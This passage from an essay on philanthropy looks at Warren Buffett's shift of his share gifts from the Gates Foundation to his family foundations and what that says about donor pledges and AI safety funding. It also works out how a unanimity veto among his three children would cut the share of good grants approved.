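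The change also did not spread his money more widely, because one dominant recipient replaced another. Fortune (2025) reported that in June 2025 Buffett gave 9.43 million shares, or 76% of the total, to the Gates Foundation and 2.92 million to the family foundations. Berkshire Hathaway's 2026 announcement assigned 9 million of 12 million shares, or 75%, to the Susan Thompson Buffett Foundation, named after his late wife.

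The episode is better evidence about donors than about how many foundations there should be. Buffett stopped giving to the Gates Foundation despite a promise he had called irrevocable, and the Anthropic founders' pledges are openly revocable. The foundation can carry on because it has Gates's fortune, but few AI safety groups have comparable backing.

Buffett's plans also create the curse in reverse. He has said that after his death his three children will have to agree unanimously on where his remaining shares go, so each will have a veto. If each child wrongly refused 40% of good grants and judged independently, only 22% of good grants would get all three votes, compared with 60% if one child decided alone.
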